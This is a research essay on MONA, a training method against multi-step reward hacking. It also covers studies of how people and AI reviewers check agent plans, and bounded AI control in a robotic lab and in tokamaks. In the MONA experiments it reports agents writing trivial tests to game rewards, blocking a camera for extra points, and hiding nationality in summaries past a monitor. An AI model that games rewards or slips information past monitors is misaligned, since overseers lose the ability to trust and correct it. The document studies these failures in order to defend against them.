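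Developers usually deal with reward hacking by correcting the reward when they notice a hack, which fails if nobody notices. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) is meant to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks that the overseer can't detect.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a₀ in state s₀ that maximises the expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

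where γ is again the discount factor. Under MONA, it learns to maximise only

rᴵ(s₀, a₀) + rᴬ(s₀, a₀)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

In ordinary training, an episode that ends well reinforces the earlier steps that led there, whether or not anybody understands why they helped. MONA prevents this by splitting each completed episode into single steps and training on each one separately. A step that sets up a later success then gets credit only through the overseer's approval. If the overseer can't see what the step is for, they have no reason to rate it above the alternatives.

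The agent can still learn long plans. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish between foresight that comes from optimisation and foresight that comes from the reward. MONA removes the first kind and keeps the second, so the agent learns to prepare for the future in ways that a person predicted would be useful.

An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could earn more by controlling that quantity directly. *MONA* proves in a short theorem that an ordinary agent, when it acts, has this incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has it only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. This is because later rewards don't appear in the MONA agent's objective. The approval does appear, so the agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer by misleading them.

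### A two-step example

Suppose an AI runs a reactor's cooling system and earns a final reward for a low temperature reading. In step one it can either clean the cooling circuit or move the temperature sensor to another pipe. The overseer sees the point of cleaning and gives it an approval of 0.6, but sees no point in moving the sensor and gives that 0.2. The overseer doesn't know that the other pipe is always cold. In step two the AI adjusts the pumps, and the best final reward it can get is 0.5 after cleaning and 1 after moving the sensor.

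| Step one | Approval | Best final reward | What ordinary training maximises | What MONA maximises in step one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the sensor | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Clean the circuit | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training teaches the AI to move the sensor, even though the total includes the overseer's low rating. The table leaves out discounting, but the result is the same for any γ above 0.8. MONA teaches the AI to clean the circuit. For this, the overseer only had to find moving the sensor less sensible than cleaning, without recognising the trick or suspecting anything.

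MONA changes nothing about step two, so if a careless technician has already moved the sensor, the AI will still learn to collect the full reward from the false reading.

Now suppose step one is to build a water tank on the hill above the plant. The overseer again sees no point in it and gives it 0.2. But in a power cut, water from the tank would flow down by gravity and cool the core, and the final reward of 1 reflects a real improvement in safety. MONA rejects the tank as well, because the numbers are the same.

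The AI could try to explain the tank. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to argue for an action before the overseer rates it, and MONA would teach the action if its approval rose above 0.6. A persuasive but false explanation for moving the sensor would have the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that letting the agent explain itself can make single-step hacking more likely.

### Three experiments

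Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. They gave both the same feedback, so any difference comes from whether later rewards affect the training of earlier steps.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, solved small programming problems in two steps. It wrote ten tests for a problem in step one and a program in step two. Its reward for the program depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rated whether each test was valid and correct, but was not told to check how much of the problem the tests covered. The training set contained 649 problems. The model was already good at these problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

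After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times, followed by a wrong program that passed it. For a list-sorting problem, it tested only an already sorted list, and its program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more of the reward it was optimising, but MONA did better on tests that neither agent had written. *MONA* presents these scores as training curves, without summary figures.

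The relative size of the rewards may have contributed to the hack. The reward for writing tests counted only a tenth as much as the reward for the program, so in ordinary training the AI lost little reward by writing worse tests. MONA never adds the two rewards together, so this imbalance doesn't affect which tests it reinforces.

The second environment used the same model to assess invented loan applications. In step one, the model summarised an application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. In step two, the model accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone, earning a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7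 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Over five runs, the MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored close to the maximum of 1. The monitor detected almost nothing in either case, with penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's didn't, which shows that the ordinary agent was passing nationality through its summaries in a form the monitor didn't detect.

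The penalty did not cause the agent to hide the information. In one run, the researchers reversed the penalty's sign by mistake, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model avoided the subject even before this training. An AI's account of its reasons can therefore be unfaithful even when honesty would bring it more reward.

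The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera sees the box and ends the game. But each box earns a point, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can push in two. The main experiments used value iteration, an exact method for solving small problems, and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. The agent didn't learn to block the camera when it optimised only one step ahead, as in MONA. It blocked the camera more often as the number of steps increased.

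The researchers also trained small neural networks on the game. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from data the DeepMind team released. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5 percent of the time and played as intended 7.7 percent of the time. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and played as intended 99.9 percent of the time. MONA also removed an existing hack in a test that started with an agent that always blocked the camera.

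These near-perfect results depended on near-perfect approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that already played the game as intended. This is like having an overseer who has built the reactor before. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to perform well, but with some planning horizons it still played well without hacking.

A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in auctions, gave inconclusive results. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to fix prices. The agents occasionally tried it but always went back to honest bidding, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

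### When the overseer approves without understanding

MONA requires the overseer to rate the first step of a bad plan below the alternatives, though the overseer doesn't have to spot the plan itself. If the overseer in the cooling example rated moving the sensor 0.7 instead of 0.2, MONA would train the AI to move it.

It is also a problem if the overseer rates a bad step as highly as a good one. Filan (2025), interviewing the DeepMind researcher David Lindner, pointed out that trivial tests can be correct, so a rater that looked only at correctness would have scored them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner agreed that MONA would then not push the agent toward either kind, but thought the model would still write reasonable tests by default. He believed that the rater had in practice scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions didn't mention thoroughness. The team never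 ran the experiment with a rater that checked only correctness. The programming result therefore probably depends on an overseer who vaguely senses that something is odd. Lindner considers this a fair model of a human, but someone who knows nothing about reactors may not have that sense about a coolant valve.

Filan also raised an objection that the AI researcher Richard Ngo had made in 2020. To rate a step, an overseer imagines where it will lead, and an AI can exploit mistakes in what they imagine. In Ngo's example, an AI is writing a book, and the overseer approves the first paragraph because they picture a book that sells well, without realising that this book is propaganda for AI. Training on approval then rewards the AI for a long-term plan that the overseer has misjudged.

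Checking what a step actually leads to can bring the hack back, even though it may seem safer. In the loan environment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the usual rating of the summary with a score based on the result a fixed copy of the model obtained from it. The agent learned to write summaries that didn't mention nationality but still led the copy to use it. The overseer must therefore approve steps based on how good they look in advance.

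Bringing in experts has a similar weakness. An overseer could base approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the AI will do. In the loan case, traders might notice the hidden information and correctly predict a high score, but the overseer would see only the favourable price and approve the summary. A reactor's overseer needs experts who will explain what is wrong with a step, since a forecast of its score could hide the problem.

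Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing approval by how safe they are. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the project alone and approves a step only if it would help them do so. Under this rule, Taylor's advisor would refuse to approve starting a reactor only if they knew they couldn't run one. The researchers consider this version too restrictive for most purposes, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't carry out. In their main experiments, the overseer instead judged how useful a step would be if the AI continued the work.

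Heath tested an approval signal learned from examples. One classifier estimated the probability that a step belonged to intended play, another the probability that it belonged to a hack, and the difference between them served as the approval. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent played as intended in only 11.9 percent of games, which leaves about 88 percent in which it did neither.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and notes that an agent which fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. He also ran most settings only once. A classifier can learn to recognise hacks only from examples somebody has already labelled, so the experiment doesn't represent an overseer who couldn't recognise a hack.

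### The cost in performance

A MONA agent will almost always earn less of the measured reward than an ordinary one, since it doesn't try to maximise the total. In the cooling example, it ends with 1.1 instead of 1.2. This is a real loss only if the reward measures what the designers want. In the programming and loan environments, the extra reward came from behaviour they didn't want. In Go, the reward for winning is exactly right, so the loss would be real. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played move 37, which top players first took for a blunder. A human overseer would have rated it poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a MONA agent could have learned it.

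MONA can provably do better than imitation. Suppose the approval for each step equals the reward that a particular expert would earn by taking over afterwards. The trained agent then does at least as well as the expert from every state, and perfectly if the expert is perfect, because it always picks the best next step for the expert to continue from.

These theorems assume that approval reflects what the expert would actually achieve, not what they believe they would. The gas engineers' approval wouldn't meet this assumption for a reactor's coolant pumps, because the engineers see no danger in turning the pumps off.

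Designers also have to decide how much counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can judge it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable harm within it. MONA doesn't prevent hacks within a single step. In the programming environment, an agent could write a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty of 0.002 points per character, so a 500-character program lost a full point, as much as it could earn by passing every test.

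Dividing a reactor project into smaller steps doesn't remove the danger, because one step still has to start the reactor. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a series of steps could also end badly even if each one looks best to the overseer. They add that an agent might develop its own goals and take a single step that commits it to pursuing them later, even though MONA doesn't reward it for doing so.

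In 2025, MONA's creators advised against using it on the systems of the time because they expected developers to catch and correct those systems' reward hacks. They wanted to develop it in advance for much more capable AI. A reader of the MONA blog post asked whether even a harmless AI of that kind would routinely enter situations unfamiliar to people. If so, MONA would hold it back where it could be most useful.

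Another reader suggested comparing MONA with an overseer that picks the actions directly. The researchers had not run this comparison, but replied that the agents' true scores rose during training, which suggests that the agents learned to do more than the overseer already could. They conceded that the programming environment is not conclusive evidence of this, because they had told the agent, but not the rater, to perform badly. Other readers wanted tests on tasks that the researchers had not chosen for being easy to hack. The researchers agreed that these tests would be valuable, but most of them had moved on to other work.

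No human rated the agents' steps in any of these experiments. The approval came from language models, classifiers or a calculation based on the right answer. The results show that an AI can learn to stay within what its overseer approves, but they don't measure how well a person would judge the steps of a project like building a reactor.

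## How well people check an AI agent's plans

The overseers in the MONA experiments were programs. Other researchers have tested human overseers, mostly on bookings, payments and programming, where participants know what a good result looks like. A few studies use questions that participants can't answer alone, which is closer to the position of Taylor's advisor.

### Six errands and their plans

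*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people to supervise an AI assistant through six everyday errands in a simulated environment. The assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 language model, wrote a numbered plan for each errand, then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer or a booking.

Each participant was in one of four groups. The first could edit the plan before the assistant started, the second could correct each action during execution, the third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan to produce the right outcome, and later whether they trusted the execution. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5. They counted trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower.

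Three of the assistant's original plans were correct and three were flawed. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could not change anything.

| Errand | Original plan | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs with the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
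| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

Trust hardly varies from row to row, although the results vary widely. The 127 participants in the two groups that could not edit plans trusted 87 percent of the flawed plans and 87 percent of the correct ones, so their approval was no evidence that a plan was good. The four-thousand-page reactor plan had the same problem, although it was far more complex than these plans about alarms and flights.

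The plan for the currency errand looked plausible but was wrong. The user wanted two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out. The tutorial had explained this rule, and participants who could edit plans had a button for splitting a step in two, but only 10 to 13 percent of them got the right result. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look trustworthy. One participant said they had "mostly left the default plans" because the plans looked fine.

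Editing also damaged good plans. The alarm task succeeded 95 percent of the time when people could change nothing, but 75 percent when they could edit only the plan. Supervising the execution helped most with the trip to Japan, where the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting participants correct its actions raised the success rate there from 6 to about 23 percent. Overall, the four groups succeeded between 47 and 56 percent of the time, with no reliable difference between them. Trust in the plans was calibrated about half the time in every group.

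Even with a top-rated plan, the assistant got the errand wrong in 235 of 717 cases (about a third), usually because it entered a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. A person could in principle have judged these plans, but the plans did not describe what the assistant would actually do.

People judged the currency errand more accurately after the assistant had acted. Among people who could not change anything, 11 percent distrusted the plan and 48 percent distrusted the execution. But an advisor needs to notice a flaw in a reactor before it starts up.

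The study has several limits. It scores trust against the quality of the plan, not the outcome, so it counts people as wrong for trusting the credit card plan even though that plan worked 78 percent of the time. The three flawed plans were also for the three errands that people in a pilot study considered riskiest, so the study can't separate the effects of flaws and risk. GPT-3.5 is also an old model. A current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to see.

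### Approving one action after another

Many agents ask for permission before each action, whether or not they have shown the user a plan. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent approve 97 percent of requests to perform a single action but reject 39 percent of plans. This suggests that they look at plans more carefully, which is a point in favour of Kosoy's diary. The rejection rate doesn't show how many bad plans they catch, because users may reject a sound plan to change what they asked for.

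Anthropic had a research company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They caught the dangerous command 13.6 percent of the time. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

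In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic called this decline in attention "approval fatigue". This is a problem for any design that relies on frequent consultation, because asking more often can't make up for a careless reviewer. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a 2026 interview and survey study, likewise found that software practitioners monitor agents more or less closely depending on the perceived risk, their trust in the agent, and how much time and energy they have.

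Anthropic published its figures to support a product, an automatic filter that blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

People do better in some everyday settings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. The agent proposed 18 actions in plain language. Seven of them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

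Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones. When a model approved routine actions and sent participants only the doubtful ones, they blocked 53.9 percent. The remaining participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40 percent.

The advance rules had little effect because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they set. When the agent then asked about an excessive action, participants approved it two-thirds of the time. Participants in all three groups still reported a high degree of control.

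Of the 34 people who approved each action individually, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counts these approvals as excessive, but they may not all have been mistakes, since many travellers might welcome such a call. The comparison with advance rules is also weaker because Yan kept recruiting for that group alone after the initial random assignment.

### Explanations and confidence

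If people miss errors because an agent's work is hard to follow, presenting it more clearly should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web, shows its plan and records every step.

The first study used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer. Participants found the records long and repetitive. The researchers then tried three kinds of summary. A flowchart of the agent's process led people to the fewest errors, while a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions led them to the most. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable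 process.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that stated the requirements and assumptions explicitly. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than with the old display. The study had only 12 participants, so these estimates are rough, and the true effect on accuracy could be anywhere from slightly harmful to clearly useful. Still, the rise in confidence is a concern for diary design, because a well-organised explanation may reassure readers without helping them find the mistake.

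The same mismatch appears in programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people tasks in which an agent wrote correct code, code that visibly failed its tests, or code with a defect that the tests didn't reveal. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects, despite feeling highly confident, because they either ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem or misread evidence that did.

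An advisor who doesn't understand reactors may also read a plan carefully and still not see what is wrong with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a situation closer to this one in *Confirmation bias*. They chose questions that people without specialist knowledge would find hard and that OpenAI's GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time. They told 192 participants that the model was usually but not always right, then let them discuss each question with it. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers.

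Reading both sides made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave them no overall advantage. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 10 percentage points on those would raise overall accuracy by 2.5 points. The finding is still relevant to Kosoy's worry about one-sided diaries, because it suggests that opposing arguments, which debate would supply, help most when the AI is mistaken.

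In a second experiment, participants researched GPT-4's longer answers online, and some also received the model's guidance on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result, that people who consulted a language model did better than both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. Part of the original success may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works when people know some things the model doesn't, but an advisor who knows nothing about reactors would have to accept every answer.

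In another study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters checked factual claims with several kinds of AI help. When the AI's verdict was wrong, seeing it with the AI's evidence and reasoning made raters do worse than they did without help (p < 0.001). Search results alone and a debate between AIs made no difference, perhaps because raters ignored them.

### Asking another AI to review the plan

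A layperson could instead ask a second AI to look for mistakes in the first one's plan. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models do this for machine learning experiments. They reconstructed experiment plans from published papers and made a second version of each with one serious flaw, which gave them 1,858 pairs. A typical plan had about 1,050 words, and the flaw changed about 2 percent of them.

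When models saw both versions of a plan and had to pick the sounder one, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, was right in both presentation orders for 77.9 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent for guessing. But a real reviewer has no sound version to compare with a doubtful plan. When the models scored each version separately, Opus 5 was again the best, scoring the sound one higher 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

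The models often identified the relevant issue but misjudged its importance. Some preferred a flawed plan because it gave more detail or followed common practice. One model identified that a plan leaked information into the experiment, then credited the plan for disclosing this. A reviewer that favours detail might prefer a reactor plan with the exact size of an inadequate pump to a sound plan that omits the figure.

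Two features of the test make it hard to infer everyday reliability from the scores. The researchers removed pairs that were easy for several models, which makes the test harder, and they estimate that only 86 percent of the remaining pairs contain a definite flaw. People with graduate training in the field checked a sample of the pairs, but they were auditing the test and knew that each pair contained a flawed version. The study therefore doesn't show how often an unaided expert would catch the flaws.

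Missing information may be the hardest flaw to detect. For example, a reactor plan might never mention cooling after shutdown. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. In the seven cases that every reviewer missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

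Using several reviewers helps, but Litvak did not count false alarms. A layperson might receive one correct warning about a pump among fifty mistaken ones and have no way to tell which to act on.

### From errands to reactors

Someone checking a flight booking knows where and when they want to travel, so if they miss a mistake, they could often have found it by looking more closely. Shorter records, fewer requests and visible warnings might therefore help. These changes would help an advisor much less if they can read every word of a reactor plan and still not be able to tell that a pump is too small.

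There is little evidence about that second situation. Participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues judged answers beyond their knowledge, but each question had a known answer, and mistakes harmed nobody. The tests with technical plans measured AI reviewers rather than laypeople. No one in these studies was asked to approve a physical project they didn't understand.

An advisor may review a reactor more carefully than Anthropic's testers reviewed commands, because the advisor would have months instead of seconds and could refuse or hire specialists, as regulators do when they review a reactor design. But nothing in the studies suggests that a good explanation from the AI could replace those specialists. People often missed errors even in errands they understood, and several kinds of help made them more confident but not more accurate.

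### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine.

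These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the electricity supply, and in August 2027 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The EU has since moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The law firm Kennedys noted in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* that the proposed delay would change the timetable but not the content of Articles 9 to 15.

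Article 14 doesn't set the share of errors an overseer has to catch. Oversight would be hard to call effective if the overseer let through 86 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. But most of the agents in these studies probably wouldn't count as high-risk, so the experiments don't show that any particular product would break the law.

These studies show that people can know about an AI's limitation and still miss its effects. In the study by He and colleagues, participants had learned that the assistant could perform only one action per step, yet most of those who could have corrected the currency plan did not. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants knew that the model was sometimes wrong, but the research they did still made them more confident in its wrong answers.

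Article 14 calls for overseers to understand the AI system, but Taylor's advisor lacks knowledge of the reactor. Even if the advisor knew exactly when the AI tends to make mistakes and how to switch it off, they might not know that the coolant pumps have to keep running afterwards.

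## AI systems that already run laboratories and fusion plasmas

People in two fields already let AI operate physical equipment without judging each action. A language model has designed tens of thousands of biology experiments for robots to carry out, and neural networks have controlled the magnets and heating of experimental fusion machines. In both fields, engineers restrict in advance what the AI can do, so nobody has to understand each action before it happens. Similar restrictions might protect an advisor who doesn't understand reactors.

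### A language model that designs experiments

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a language model released in August 2025, to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston. OpenAI announced the results in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), and Smith, Wong and colleagues give the details in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

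Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins without living cells. Chemists mix DNA that encodes the protein with lysate, the working contents of broken-up bacteria, and add salts, sugars and other ingredients. The ingredients interact, so the best mixture is hard to predict. GPT-5's task was to make one fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible over repeated rounds.

1. GPT-5 designed a batch of plates. Each plate had 384 tiny wells and tested 78 mixtures in four copies each, with 20 microlitres in a well.
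2. A program checked every design and rejected those that broke its rules.
3. Other software translated the accepted designs into instructions for the robots, which mixed the ingredients, incubated them and measured the protein.
4. GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote a notebook entry about them and designed the next batch.

Over six months, the laboratory completed six rounds with 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures, by Smith and colleagues' count. OpenAI gives 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures, which Smith and colleagues report as the total for the whole project. The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 percent less than the best published result of $698, and its yield was 27 percent higher.

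GPT-5 doesn't deserve all the credit for this. Before the fourth round, the researchers improved the DNA and the lysate, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that held the previous record. Performance then jumped, but the experiment didn't separate the effects of these changes. The result may also not apply to many other proteins. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on twelve others, only six appeared in a standard laboratory test. All the researchers were current or former employees of the two companies, which also funded the work.

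### What people decided and what the checks missed

The checking program enforced the layout of the plate, the number of copies, the control samples, the list of available ingredients and the volumes that the robots could dispense. The researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed because some failed. Ginkgo's staff wrote all of the robots' procedures, so GPT-5 could decide what went into a well but not how the machines moved. Smith and colleagues call this a "predefined operational envelope". People also prepared and loaded the ingredients, monitored the laboratory remotely and changed several solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately.

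These rules ensured that the laboratory could run an experiment and measure the result, but they did not test whether a mixture was dangerous. The work was safe mainly because people had put only suitable ingredients on the list. A harmful mixture could pass the same kind of check if its ingredients were available. OpenAI acknowledges that the results may have implications for biosecurity.

Like Kosoy's diary, GPT-5's notebook recorded the AI's interpretations of the data and its reasons for trying something. But judging these explanations in advance had no clear benefit. In the first three rounds, a second language model, told to act as a senior scientist, scored each design and its justification. In the next two, the researchers selected at random from the designs that had passed the checks. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and costs also fell in the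 rounds without scoring. The project didn't need a reliable judge because a bad mixture wasted only a few drops of liquid.

The notebook was more useful as a place for GPT-5 to suggest ingredients that were not on the list. GPT-5 suggested so many that the researchers asked it to rank them. Only people could add ingredients to the list, and the researchers then bought the suggested ones that were commercially available. Several ended up in the best mixtures.

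The researchers found serious flaws in two of the 480 plates, both after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 changed the volume of a buffer that every well had to contain, to make room for other ingredients. The mixture fitted the 20-microlitre limit on paper, but the wells received more, so the plan did not match what the robots dispensed, even though software had translated it directly into their instructions. The researchers added a rule to prevent this. In the other, GPT-5 made a mistake in converting units, and the wells contained only two sugars.

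A plate that produces no protein is easy to notice, but a mistake that only lowered the yield could have passed for an ordinary poor result, so the count of two may be too low.

### Learned control of a fusion plasma

People could have reviewed every mixture in the laboratory, which would have taken about 2,460 hours at five minutes each. That kind of review isn't possible in fusion experiments.

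A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. The plasma can become unstable within milliseconds, so a control system has to keep adjusting the magnets. Engineers traditionally build this system from many separate controllers and redesign much of it for each new plasma shape.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues replaced those controllers with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In Hale's *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (2026), the Princeton researcher Andy Rothstein explains that a focused human operator takes seconds to respond.

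The researchers trained the network on up to 5,000 copies of a simulator running at once, which usually took one to three days. They varied the plasma's pressure, electrical resistance and current profile between runs without giving the network the values, so it had to learn to control the plasma across all of them. On the real machine, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed control to the network at a preset time.

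The people in charge approved a goal, such as a plasma shape and current for each moment of the experiment, and a network that had performed well in simulation. They had no written plan to review, and nobody could have followed the network's next thousand commands by reading the 266,280 adjustable numbers it consisted of.

Degrave and colleagues built the safety limits into the training. If the simulated plasma or coils crossed a limit, for example on coil current, the simulation stopped and the network received a large penalty. The same happened if the simulation entered conditions where they knew the simulator was inaccurate. Like the agents that stay close to what a mentor has done, the network learned to avoid situations the simulator could not predict reliably, but here engineers had to identify those situations first.

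In the basic test, the network kept the plasma's edge about 0.75 centimetres from the target on average. In another test, it held two separate plasmas in the machine for a fifth of a second. When the researchers gave it only the goal of maintaining the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma rounder, which eliminated one kind of instability.

A network can exceed a limit it learned in training. Degrave and colleagues acknowledge that their network might cause a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma that can damage a large machine. For a tokamak that can't tolerate disruptions, they recommend a separate layer of protection, such as a simpler backup controller or an interlock that intervenes automatically. Delegating to a human, as a DRL agent does, would be too slow here, so the backup has to be another machine.

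### Hard limits on a larger machine

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN, a system that enforces limits while a tokamak is running. The team has used it on DIII-D, in San Diego. About every 20 milliseconds, it collects measurements, uses machine learning models to assess or predict the state of the plasma, and calculates commands for devices such as heating beams and gas valves.

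In one experiment, a network trained by reinforcement learning had full control of the heating power, within fixed limits. In another, a model predicted a tearing mode about 200 milliseconds in advance. A tearing mode is an instability that disturbs the magnetic field holding the plasma. The response followed a rule that people could read. If the predicted probability rose above 10 percent, the first microwave beam moved to prevent the instability, and if it rose above 20 percent, the second beam moved too.

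Three rules restrict what PACMAN can do:

- If a measurement is missing or invalid, any controller that depends on it sends no command.
- If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same device, neither command takes effect, and the operators receive a warning.
- A final step keeps every command between a fixed minimum and maximum. If the maximum heating power were 10 megawatts, for example, a request for 12 would become 10.

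These rules add to the limits in other parts of the machine's control system. PACMAN doesn't yet shut the plasma down automatically when something goes wrong. Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggest adding a planned shutdown sequence. Designing that sequence requires research, because operators have to reduce the plasma's current and energy without setting off a disruption. Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) tested learned shutdown sequences on TCV in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*.

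Other groups have moved learned control to new machines. Next Step Fusion's chief executive says in NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion* that the company controlled magnetic coils on DIII-D, which is nearly twice the size of TCV. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports a demonstration on Britain's MAST Upgrade tokamak.

Google DeepMind, which developed the TCV controller with Swiss researchers, announced a partnership in October 2025 with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. The company describes in *With AI alliance, Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next* how it uses DeepMind's simulator to plan SPARC's operation, and says that AI could later form part of the tokamak's real-time control system. Antipov (2026) reported in *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд.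 ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* that NVIDIA and DeepMind would help build a simulation of SPARC, called a digital twin, that would learn from each run and predict the plasma between runs. These plans are not evidence that AI can control SPARC safely.

### Why limits can work without understanding each action

The table compares what people contribute in each case.

| System | What people approve | What limits the AI | When people can correct a mistake |
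|---|---|---|---|
| Biology laboratory | The goal, the ingredients and the robots' procedures | Automatic checks before a plate runs | Between plates |
| TCV | The target plasma and the trained network | Penalties during training | Between runs |
| DIII-D | The targets, the models and the range for each device | Checks and fixed limits on every command | Mostly between runs |

Limits can replace supervision if no permitted action is a trap action in any state that the AI can reach through permitted actions. People then don't need to know which action the AI will choose or why. This condition is the first half of Kosoy's definition of a sane advisor, applied to the equipment instead of a person.

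The laboratory comes close to meeting this condition. With only 20 ingredients and five possible amounts of each, GPT-5 would have 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations to choose from before applying the limit on total volume. Nobody could review them all, but if the ingredients are harmless in every combination, the worst result is a useless plate.

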